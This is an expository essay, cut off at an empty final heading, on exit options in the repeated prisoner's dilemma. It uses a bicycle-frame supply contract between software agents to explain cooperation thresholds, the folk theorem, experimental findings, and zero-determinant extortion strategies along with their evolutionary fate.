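# Exit, Cooperation and Exploitation Among Artificial Agents

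## What it means to be unable to leave an interaction

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, their behaviour depends partly on whether either of them can stop. Game theorists call an action that ends the interaction with the current partner an exit option. Economists, biologists, political scientists and psychologists have studied what happens when players have this option, lack it, or can choose among partners. Most of this work concerns people, firms, governments and animals, but it is also relevant to artificial agents, which are programs that buy, negotiate or schedule for someone. Whoever deploys these agents also decides whether they may leave a partner and what happens to them if they do.

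Suppose one software agent buys frames for a bicycle maker and another sells them for a workshop, under a five-year contract that neither firm can leave. The firms are about the same size, and a breakdown would hurt both equally. Every week each agent can do its part properly or skimp: the workshop's agent can ship frames that barely pass inspection, and the buyer's agent can pay late or invent complaints to get a discount. Now suppose one clause is changed so that the buyer may switch suppliers at a week's notice, while the workshop, which has retooled for this one customer, must still serve out the term. Both agents have the same weekly choices as before, but only the buyer can leave.

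One prediction is that agents that cannot leave an interaction will be more likely to cooperate. An agent that ships bad frames will face the same buyer every week and cannot avoid the buyer's response. The rival prediction is that being unable to leave makes exploitation more likely, because an agent that cannot leave has to accept whatever terms it is offered.

Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, compares two views of exit in federations, where the players are member governments and leaving means secession. She notes that a large literature treats exit options as good for whoever holds them, because a believable threat to leave strengthens a bargaining position. The opposing argument goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Cooperation often depends on a commitment to punish shirkers, but punishing also hurts the punisher, and a member that can leave may do so instead of punishing.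 In Bednar's model, a mediocre exit option, one worse than membership in a thriving union, limits how severe the punishments can be. Compliance then drops, and the members end up worse off for having the option. She advises such governments to make exit as unattractive as they can.

Readers of the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted "exit" with "voice" (complaining and pressing for change from within), have a similar disagreement. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects to the conclusion that power comes only from being able to leave easily. He argues that this view ignores how difficulty leaving pushes people to organise and speak up.

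The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they tend to concern different situations. Bednar looks for outcomes in which every member behaves alike, while the bargaining argument is most convincing when one side can leave and the other can't. As a starting guess, then, the original bicycle contract would lead to cooperation and the amended one to exploitation. But two equals who can't leave can also spend five years skimping on each other, and a buyer that could exploit its supplier may not do it.

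### The game and its payoffs

The standard model of the weekly choice is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects and receives one of four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game requires only that T > R > P > S (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Two sets of payoff values are enough to show nearly everything that matters about exit.

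| Outcome for a player | Symbol | Common payoffs | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, partner cooperates | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | R | 3 | 2 |
| Both defect | P | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates, partner defects | S | 0 | −1 |

With the common payoffs, if the workshop cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the workshop defects, the buyer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the buyer the higher payoff in either case, and the same is true for the workshop, so two players who each look after their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

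Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and collect 5.

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) uses the donation game, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each gain 3 and lose 1, for a net payoff of 2. Defecting instead of cooperating saves a player 1 whatever the partner does, whereas under the common payoffs it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If both players defect, each gets 0, the same as if they had never met.

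This changes when the players meet again. Models of repeated play usually use a continuation probability δ, the chance that the pair plays another round if neither player leaves. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a pair can expect ten rounds when δ = 0.9 and two when δ = 0.5. John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of ending is equivalent to discounting later payoffs at a fixed rate. A low δ can therefore represent an agent that its owner may soon shut down, or one that gives little weight to later payoffs.

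In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any history of play, and the definition of Nash equilibrium applies to these rules. An agent that defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 in that round, getting 5 instead of 3. If the partner responds by defecting forever, the agent loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. With enough rounds to come, these losses outweigh the gain, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. But two agents that defect in every round, whatever the other does, are still in equilibrium, as they would be in a single round, because neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

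### Ways of being unable to leave

The textbook version of this repeated game has no exit action. The players choose between cooperating and defecting until chance ends the game. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, call this unrealistic as a model of social behaviour because it forces individuals to take part. A software agent can actually be in this position, since it cannot drop its partner if nobody has given it a command for doing so.

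More often an agent can leave, but only at a loss. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, mention legal costs, losses on selling jointly held assets, and the damage to reputation that follows a firing or a divorce. Whether such a loss traps an agent depends on how much it would gain per round by leaving and how many rounds remain. Suppose the workshop's agent is stuck in mutual defection at 1 a round and could earn 2 elsewhere. With δ = 0.9 it has ten rounds ahead on average, so leaving is worth 10 and an exit fee of 8 will not keep it there. With δ = 0.5 it has only two, so leaving is worth 2 and the same fee will keep it there. A party is trapped if it is barred from leaving, or if it would lose more by leaving than it loses through the mistreatment. A fee can therefore trap one agent and not another, or trap an agent late in a contract that it could have left earlier.

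An agent can also have an exit that is free and still useless, because nothing better lies beyond it. What a player can expect to get after leaving is its outside option. In Khodarinova and Webb's model, which uses the common payoffs, anyone who leaves gets a fixed amount in every later round. When that amount is below 1, less than mutual defection pays, the results look like those of the ordinary game without exit. (Above 3 the problem reverses, and the population drifts towards everyone living alone.)

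*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early work on artificial agents, reaches a similar result in a different way. It lets players opt out of a game with a limited number of rounds and meet a new opponent, though opting out yields a payoff somewhat below P. If all players are perfectly rational, the option changes nothing, because the new opponent will defect just as the old one did.

People don't quite follow this logic. In theory, nobody should end a relationship for less than mutual defection pays. When the exit in Wilson and Wu's experiment paid far less than that, subjects rarely took it, but cooperation was still higher than in the version with no exit. A player who takes a bad exit also lowers the partner's payoff, so even a bad exit can serve as a threat.

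### Leaving for a payoff or for a partner

In some models a player who leaves gets a fixed payoff, and in others a new partner, and the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford entry describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma in which a player who stays out gets a payoff between P and R. In some accounts the player acts alone, like a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with another, while in others the player waits in the hope of finding a more suitable partner later.

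When leaving an interaction brings a fixed payoff, its value doesn't depend on how others behave. If a bicycle maker's alternative is to weld its own frames at a known cost, its agent can work out what leaving is worth without knowing anything about other workshops. The value of leaving to find a new partner, however, depends on who else is looking for one. In the model of Graser and colleagues, players whose partnerships have ended go into a pool and draw new partners at random, knowing nothing of their past. The pool overrepresents players who walked out and players whose partners walked out on them, so the value of the outside option changes when players' behaviour changes.

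New partners also change how leaving affects punishment. Graser and colleagues write that a player can leave to escape punishment, but that leaving a partner who isn't cooperating is itself a punishment. Escape matters most when an unsuspecting new partner is available, since a player can then defect on one partner after another.

### Who can leave

| Who can leave | The bicycle contract | What a mistreated party can do |
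|---|---|---|
| Neither (a locked-in pair) | Both agents serve out the five years | Retaliate inside the relationship |
| Both | Either agent may end the contract at a week's notice | Retaliate or leave, though the offender may leave first |
| Only one | The buyer may switch supplier, the workshop may not | The buyer can retaliate or leave; the workshop can only retaliate |

Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, call the two responses in the last column partner control and partner choice. Partner control means using punishment and reward to change how a partner behaves, and it is the only option for a locked-in pair. Partner choice means picking, keeping or dropping partners. Martin and Cushman argue that when everyone has other partners to turn to, those who exploit their partners become isolated and lose the benefits of dealing with anyone.

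Real interactions fit these rows imperfectly. Graser and colleagues place them along a spectrum, from partners who cannot separate at all to partners who can separate after any round. Even when both parties are free to leave, one may have much better alternatives than the other.

In Khodarinova and Webb's model, as in Wilson and Wu's experiment, one player's decision to leave ends the relationship for both, so exit also works as dismissal. A buyer that can leave can therefore force the workshop to fall back on whatever alternatives it has, which may ruin a workshop tooled up for a single customer. The table also doesn't show how much power each agent has within the relationship. Two agents in the top row can be badly matched if, say, one of them keeps the only record of what was delivered.

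### Cooperation, exploitation and domination

In these games, cooperation is a move a player makes, while exploitation depends on how the gains are divided and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and separates harmful cases from mutually beneficial ones, which leave both sides better off. In one of its examples, John Locke argues that if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 because he will have to pay. The captain may still gain from the purchase, since the alternative is losing his ship.

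Philosophers disagree about what makes exploitation unfair. For agents in games, we can use a narrower definition in which one agent exploits another if it takes a lopsided share of the gains from an interaction because the other cannot refuse to take part. An experimenter can observe the shares and vary whether refusal is possible.

Much of this can happen even when most moves are cooperative. Suppose that under the common payoffs the workshop cooperates every week and the buyer every other week. Three quarters of all moves are then cooperative. The buyer averages 4 a week and the workshop 1.5. The workshop would get only 1 from mutual defection, so it loses by responding with permanent defection. The buyer could cut its cooperation to one week in three before the workshop's average fell to 1, and two thirds of all moves would still be cooperative. If the workshop had an alternative worth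 2 a week, the buyer would have to cooperate at least two weeks in three to keep it. These figures don't determine where the two will end up, because the buyer would lose far more than the workshop from permanent defection, and the workshop would have a real threat if it could commit itself to retaliating.

The two sides can also be unequal in their payoffs, which counting their moves won't reveal. *If all trade is voluntary then what is exploitation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes two people who can get a pie only by dealing with each other. One is starving, and the other refuses to trade for less than 90% of the pie. They trade and both gain, but the next day the person who got a tenth is starving again and no better able to refuse.

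Exit also complicates the counting. *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2018) notes a consensus that adding an exit option benefits cooperation, but scant research on its effect on social welfare. An exit option can easily raise the cooperation rate without raising welfare. Suppose half of a hundred pairs always cooperate, the other half always defect, and the defecting pairs dissolve, with each player taking an outside payoff of 1. Cooperation among the surviving pairs rises from 50% to 100%, though nobody plays differently or earns more.

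Domination is different again because it need not show up in moves or payoffs. One party dominates another when it has standing power to treat the other as it likes, whether or not it uses that power, and the other depends on the relationship. A buyer's agent that pays the workshop on time every week for five years may be both cooperating with it and dominating it throughout. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. In Pettit's view, the worker still speaks only with the employer's permission. Exit matters because it affects how much someone depends on the relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes an early account by the political theorist Frank Lovett, who held that someone who can easily find an equally good job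 probably depends too little on the present one for domination to occur.

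## Why locked-in equals can cooperate, and why they need not

In the original bicycle contract, neither agent can leave and neither firm is stronger than the other. No outsider will punish an agent for skimping, so its only selfish reason to cooperate is how its partner may respond in later weeks. Whether that is enough depends on the payoffs and on how many more weeks the agents expect. Even when it is enough, the pair may settle into something much worse than cooperation.

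### How repetition supports cooperation

Grim trigger is the simplest rule that gives a partner a reason to cooperate. An agent following it cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every remaining round. Suppose the workshop's agent plays grim trigger under the common payoffs, with δ = 0.9. If the buyer's agent always cooperates, it can expect ten rounds at 3 each, or 30 in all. If it defects at once, it can expect 5 and then nine rounds at 1 each, or 14 in all. With δ = 0.5, both choices give an expected total of 6, and with any lower δ, defecting gives more.

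In general, cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains in the round when it defects, and the denominator is that gain plus the R − P it loses in each later round. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. In the donation game, T is b, R is b − c and P is 0, so the threshold is c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

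A threat works only if the partner believes it, and a player that punishes a defector also gives up its own payoff of 3 a round. Grim trigger's threat is still believable because, once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if both players followed them.

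Tit-for-Tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the round before. It became famous through computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tit-for-Tat won the first tournament and then the second, even though all 63 entrants in the second had the results of the first. Its reputation has since slipped. In a later tournament closely modeled on Axelrod's, it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

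Forgiveness also makes Tit-for-Tat a weaker deterrent under the common payoffs. A partner can defect once, cooperate while Tit-for-Tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. The partner gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next, so Tit-for-Tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-Tat is also not subgame perfect in general. If one of two patient Tit-for-Tat players defects, the other would do better to overlook it than to retaliate and start a long exchange of alternating defections.

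Slips like this matter for a pair that has to stay together. A workshop may ship a bad batch by accident, and if both partners play grim trigger, that one batch ends cooperation for good. Two Tit-for-Tat players who each make occasional mistakes average 2.25 a round in a long enough game, the same as if both had chosen each move by coin toss. More generous versions, which let some defections pass, do better. A formula that the encyclopedia credits to Molander gives the highest rate of forgiveness that doesn't reward stingier partners. For the common payoffs, that rate is one defection in three.

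Another problem with the bicycle contract is that both agents know when it ends. In the last week, neither has anything to lose by skimping. Since both will skimp then whatever happens, neither has anything to lose in the week before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first week. Perfectly rational agents who are locked in for a known term should therefore never cooperate. But this argument is fragile because it depends on each agent being certain that the other is rational, and certain of the other's certainty. Even a slight chance that the partner is following a different strategy can make it rational to cooperate for much of the term.

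Experiments partly support the argument. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that subjects cooperated more in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a fixed one. Cooperation in fixed-length games also tends to collapse as the end approaches, but people often cooperate for a good while first.

Tit-for-Tat and grim trigger both start by cooperating with a stranger, which is safe only because the stranger cannot leave to avoid retaliation. Graser and colleagues point out that Tit-for-Tat is no longer an equilibrium once players can leave for a new partner.

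### What else repetition supports

According to the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its reservation value (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*). A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst a partner can do is defect forever, and the best response is to defect too, so the reservation value is P.

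The proof is easy in this game. The players follow any pattern of moves that gives each of them more than P on average, and both defect forever as soon as either departs from it. An earlier theorem by James Friedman covered punishments of this kind. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern, which is why people usually cite the theorem, but the proof also works for unfair patterns.

The bicycle buyer that cooperated only every other week followed a lopsided pattern of this kind. More generally, if A defects on a cooperating B in a fraction p of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, A averages 3(1 − p) + 5p, or 3 + 2p, per round. B gets 3 when both cooperate and nothing when A defects, so it averages 3 − 3p.

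| Share of rounds in which A defects (p) | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 |

Very patient players can sustain every row of this table except the last, where B gets only the mutual-defection payoff and so loses nothing by rebelling. The players' joint payoff is 6 − p, so it falls as A's share grows.

If A defects every other week and δ = 0.9, B still does better to go along every week. In a week when A is due to defect, B can expect 14.2 from then on if it goes along and 10 if it refuses. In a week when both are due to cooperate, B can expect 15.8 if it goes along and 14 if it defects. In this equilibrium, B's threat of permanent defection only keeps A cooperating every other week.

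This arrangement requires more patience than fair cooperation. If δ were below about 0.84, B would defect in the good weeks and the pattern would end, whereas equal cooperation requires a δ of only 0.5. A longer future therefore makes cooperation more secure but, past a certain point, also makes exploitation sustainable.

An outside option limits how much A can exploit B, even if B never leaves. If B could get 2 a round elsewhere, it could hold A to the row for p = 1/3, where A averages 3.67. In theory, as Wilson and Wu note, the option must be worth more than mutual defection to have this effect, because B can already guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

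Since A and B are equals, the theorem also permits the reverse outcome, in which B does better than A, as well as mutual defection in every round. The payoffs alone don't determine which of these outcomes a pair will reach. The economist Jean Tirole called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". A player might try to determine the outcome by committing to an extortionate strategy, but then the result depends on who can commit, which the payoffs don't specify.

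Evolution or learning might lead agents to cooperate, if successful strategies crowd out the rest. In simulations described by the Stanford encyclopedia, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let strategies compete for ten million generations, with occasional mutants, and 90% of the runs reached steady mutual cooperation. Most of those populations played a rule close to "repeat your last move if it paid well, otherwise switch". In their earlier simulations, which allowed only strategies that react to the partner's last move, most runs ended in universal defection unless something very close to Tit-for-Tat was present at the start.

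Graser and colleagues explain why any equilibrium in models of this sort can be overturned. In a population of Tit-for-Tat players nobody defects, so a mutant that has lost the ability to retaliate does just as well as the others. By chance such mutants may take over, and then unconditional defectors can invade. In a population of defectors, a mutant that defects first but would return a partner's cooperation also does as well as the others, and if it spreads, a strategy that opens by cooperating can take over. Populations of locked-in pairs therefore move back and forth between cooperation and defection.

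### What locked-in people do

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. Subjects played a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner until chance ended the game, so within each game they were a locked-in pair of equals. They then began a new game, usually with someone else. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had worked on the papers that supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in the data from the other papers.

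They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game equivalent to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Estimated cooperation in round 1 | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ. With experience, people learn to defect when the future is short and to cooperate when it is long. This is probably why early experiments, which gave each subject a single game per treatment, found so little effect of repetition. In the middle column, δ = 0.5 is above this game's threshold of 1/3, so cooperation is an equilibrium, yet after fifteen games about half of the subjects would still open by defecting.

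The same gap appears across the whole data set. By the seventh game, 14% of subjects cooperated in round 1 where mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49% did where it was. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, reports that cooperation declined to low levels as subjects gained experience when it could not be an equilibrium. So meeting the threshold is necessary for cooperation, at least among experienced players, but it is a poor guide to whether a given pair will cooperate.

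Part of the explanation is that the threshold assumes a partner who is known to play grim trigger, whereas a real player has to guess. Suppose, under the common payoffs with δ = 0.9, that the partner plays either grim trigger or permanent defection. Against grim trigger, a player earns 30 by playing grim trigger too and 14 by always defecting. Against a permanent defector, it earns 9 by playing grim trigger and 10 by always defecting. Playing grim trigger therefore risks 1 to gain 16, and is worthwhile if there is at least a 6% chance that the partner will reciprocate. At δ = 0.6 that chance has to be at least 50%, and at δ = 0.5 the player has to be certain.

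Economists call cooperation risk dominant when a 50% chance that the other player will cooperate is enough to make it worthwhile. This requires δ of at least 0.6 under the common payoffs and 0.5 in the donation game, both higher than the basic thresholds. Unlike the basic condition, risk dominance also depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as little as in games played only once. Where it was risk dominant, 56% cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth.

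Even when cooperation is risk dominant, most subjects may not cooperate. With δ = 0.875, 86% of subjects cooperated when a lone cooperator lost a third as much as mutual cooperation gained. When the loss was three and a half times the gain, no more than 35% cooperated, although cooperation was still risk dominant. Cooperation rates were high only where subjects needed very little confidence in their partners.

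A subject's confidence seems to have depended partly on luck. If the previous partner had opened by cooperating, the subject was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually a different person. A previous game that happened to last fifteen rounds instead of five added about 6 points. Two groups with the same rules could therefore come to cooperate at different rates because of how their first few games went.

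Dal Bó and Fréchette found that almost all the behaviour they could identify followed simple rules. Permanent defection, grim trigger and Tit-for-Tat together accounted for most strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments with estimates. In one treatment with δ = 0.75 and payoffs not far from the common ones, the estimated shares were 30% permanent defection, 21% grim trigger and 40% Tit-for-Tat. Unconditional cooperation stayed below 10% in all but one treatment. When experimenters added noise, so that a partner's defection might be an accident, subjects became more likely to wait for a second or third bad result before punishing, or to return to cooperation afterwards.

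People in repeated games seem to cooperate mostly out of calculation. In one experiment, subjects could make their move depend on whether the round was the last, and they defected more often when it was. People who gave more to a stranger in a separate generosity test were no more likely to cooperate in repeated games where cooperation was an equilibrium. These findings are evidence against treating cooperation between locked-in pairs as goodwill, or expecting it to continue once the threat behind it is gone.

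The closest the survey comes to a direct test of the effect of having a fixed partner is an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, with δ = 0.9. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout a game, while others met a random, anonymous member of a group of six or fourteen in each round. Cooperation rose slightly with experience in the fixed pairs. In the groups it fell to about the level expected in single-round games, even though retaliation for a defection could in theory have spread through the group until it reached the defector. Nobody chose to leave, so the experiment provides little evidence about exit itself, but it shows how much people rely on being able to respond to the same partner.

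Lock-in makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. When these pairs of equals failed to cooperate, they usually ended in mutual defection. A grim-trigger or Tit-for-Tat player loses one round to a permanent defector and then defects as well, so both receive the mutual-defection payoff from then on. The lopsided pattern, in which B keeps cooperating with a partner that regularly defects, hardly fits the rules that most subjects followed. However, I would not draw strong conclusions from its absence.

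The games lasted about three rounds on average, so a player had little time to teach its partner to accept less, and the payoffs favoured neither side.

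## Extortion in repeated games

A player who wants a partner to accept less needs a rule that makes accepting less the partner's best reply. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such rules exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and that a player can follow one while remembering only the last round. The player can ensure that it gains three, five or ten times as much as its partner by choosing its next move at random with the right odds. The partner still influences how much both gain, but not the ratio.

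Press and Dyson count gains from P, the mutual-defection payoff. A strategy is extortionate if it enforces

(own score − P) = χ × (other's score − P)

with χ, the extortion factor, greater than 1. The scores are averages per round over a very long game. At χ = 1 both players gain equally, and Tit-for-Tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

### How one player can fix the ratio

Suppose the buyer's agent in the original bicycle contract, which neither side can leave, aims for three times the workshop's gain under the common payoffs. It needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous week.

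| Last week (buyer, workshop) | Buyer's gain over P | Workshop's gain over P | Buyer's gain minus 3 × workshop's | Chance that the buyer now cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Buyer cooperated, workshop defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Buyer defected, workshop cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The odds come from dividing the fourth column by 26. After a week in which it cooperated, the buyer's agent switches to defecting with probability 4/26 or 13/26, depending on what the workshop did. If it defected while the workshop cooperated, it switches to cooperating with probability 7/26, and if both defected, it never switches.

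Over a long game, the buyer's agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, since it can't stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. So when the fourth column's entries are added up week by week, the negative ones cancel the positive ones. That sum also equals the buyer's total gain minus three times the workshop's, so if it is zero, the buyer has gained three times as much as the workshop. The workshop can affect how often each outcome occurs, but it can't stop the switches from balancing.

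Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a proof along these lines in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson's proof sets a determinant to zero, which is why researchers call the whole family zero-determinant strategies.

Some members of the family fix the partner's score. If the buyer's agent cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after the four outcomes, the workshop will average 2 a week whatever it does. The buyer's agent can set this average anywhere from 1 to 3, and by changing it slowly could reward the workshop for any behaviour the agent selected. The agent cannot fix its own score this way.

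A longer memory does not help the workshop. Press and Dyson show that, against a partner who remembers only one round, any strategy with a longer memory earns the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only one round. In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, Ueda (2026) notes a later proof by Akin that also covers partners with longer memories.

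### What the victim gets, and what an exit would change

If the workshop always cooperates, only the first and third rows of the table can occur. The buyer's switches into and out of defection balance when there are seven weeks of mutual cooperation for every four in which the buyer defects. The workshop then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the buyer averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over P are 10/11 and 30/11. If the workshop always defects, the pair ends in mutual defection and both get 1. Any other strategy gives the workshop between 1 and 1.91, so full cooperation is its best reply.

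For other values of χ, a victim who always cooperates averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the extortioner (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ).

| χ | Rounds in which the extortioner defects | Extortioner's average | Victim's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 8/3 | 33% | 3.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 36% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 47% | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| rising without limit | towards 67% | towards 4.33 | towards 1 |

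Extortion has a limit even without an exit, because a victim who gets barely more than 1 has barely any reason to cooperate. But an exit imposes a much tighter limit. Suppose the workshop could leave at no cost for an outside option worth 2 a week. At χ = 3 it would leave, because it gets only 1.91. To keep it, the buyer's agent would need (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) to be at least 2, so χ could be at most 8/3. As with the lopsided patterns described earlier, an exit worth 2 limits the buyer to 3.67, so the buyer loses very little.

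A better outside option limits how much the victim can be extorted. An outside option of 1.5 allows a χ of up to 6, one of 2.5 allows only about 1.56, and one of 3 allows no extortion. At χ = 3, the workshop would gain only 1/11 a week by leaving for an option worth 2, so even a small exit fee could keep it from leaving.

### Why an adapting opponent is the ideal victim

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and pays no attention to why its partner behaves as it does. A player with a "theory of mind" realises that the partner has chosen a strategy and might change it.

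An evolutionary player will learn to let itself be exploited. Suppose the workshop's agent has been defecting every week against the χ = 3 buyer, then cooperates once and goes back to defecting. Cooperating lowers its score by 1 that week. The buyer's agent cooperates the next week with probability 7/26, and once it starts, it continues with probability 1/2 each week, so the workshop can expect 7/13 of a week of cooperation in all. Each week of the buyer's cooperation gives the workshop 4 more than mutual defection would, so its expected gain is about 2.15, more than twice what it lost. The agent learns to cooperate more, and as it does, its score rises and the buyer's rises three times as fast.

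Press and Dyson simulated this process with χ = 5. The adapting player made small changes to its strategy that raised its score. They tried ten versions, which differed in which parts of the strategy were easier to change. In every run the player ended at its best possible score, 1.59, while the extortioner got its own maximum of 3.94. They had no proof that adaptation always ends there, but they found no exception in a much larger number of trials.

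A player with a theory of mind can refuse to be extorted. If the workshop defected permanently, it would lose 0.91 a week and the buyer would lose 2.73, so the buyer might settle for a smaller χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner is watching and might change its strategy. If it has fixed its strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", the victim gives up its own payoff and gets nothing in return.

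The extortioner's advantage therefore comes from being unable or unwilling to adapt. This matters for software agents because an owner can easily deploy one with a fixed rule, whereas a person who plans to hold out may lose their nerve. The buyer's agent would lose this advantage if it too adapted to its payoffs. Against a partner who always cooperates, it could get 5 a week by always defecting, compared with 3.73 from extortion, so it would drift towards permanent defection, and the workshop would then stop cooperating.

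### When extortion spreads and when it dies out

In an evolving population, a successful strategy becomes common and so meets itself more often. This is a serious problem for extortioners because they never cooperate after mutual defection. When two of them meet, they will sooner or later both defect, and then keep defecting forever. Each then gets only P, which is less than other strategies can earn, even against an extortioner.

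Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, illustrate the problem by matching the strategy that holds its partner to 2 against win-stay, lose-shift, the repeat-or-switch rule from Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. The controlling strategy won every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 each when they meet, while two controllers get 2 each. Win-stay, lose-shift drove the controllers extinct whatever their initial share of the population.

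*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a much larger tournament of 204 strategies. The χ = 3 extortioner outscored its opponent in 86% of its matches but came 202nd by average score, because more than two thirds of its rounds ended in mutual defection. Tit-for-Tat never outscored an opponent, yet came 69th. The top strategies, which had been trained to maximise their scores, were selective, exploiting many of the weaker opponents and cooperating with the stronger ones.

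Controllers can be selective by recognising their own kind. Adami and Hintze gave their controllers a tag that let them cooperate with each other while still controlling everybody else. The tagged controllers could take over a population of permanent defectors if they made up more than 20% of it at the start. They needed more than 69% if the defectors also recognised and cooperated with each other. Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived, since other strategies can evolve to copy the tag.

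Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners can nonetheless help cooperation evolve. Like other strategies that return a partner's cooperation, they can spread by chance among permanent defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them. In the simulations, adding extortioners to a population of defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players made win-stay, lose-shift more common relative to defection in the long run. Adding Tit-for-Tat had the same effect. Extortioners were never the most common type.

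The success of extortion depends on population size. With χ = 3, win-stay, lose-shift beats extortion in any population of more than four. When Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund allowed every strategy that depends on the last round, extortion did better than chance only in populations of about ten or fewer, given the payoffs they used. In a small group, beating one's partner is nearly the same as beating the average, so a strategy can spread by lowering others' payoffs.

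Extortion does much better when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners on one side never deal with each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither managed to extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting quickly to their particular host. But in the long run the hosts came to use extortion, the symbionts adapted by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share.

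The slower side wins because it keeps its strategy long enough for the other side to adapt to it. A host that adapted as quickly as its symbionts would respond to their cooperation by defecting, and the arrangement would collapse. By analogy, if the buyer's firm updates its agent once a year while the workshop's agent adjusts every week, the buyer is in the position of the host. The payoffs don't favour the buyer and neither side can leave, but the workshop's agent does nearly all the adapting. This is an exception to the usual expectation that equals who are locked in together will either cooperate or both defect. It seems quite likely to arise among artificial agents, because their owners decide when the agents learn.

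### Who gives in and who refuses

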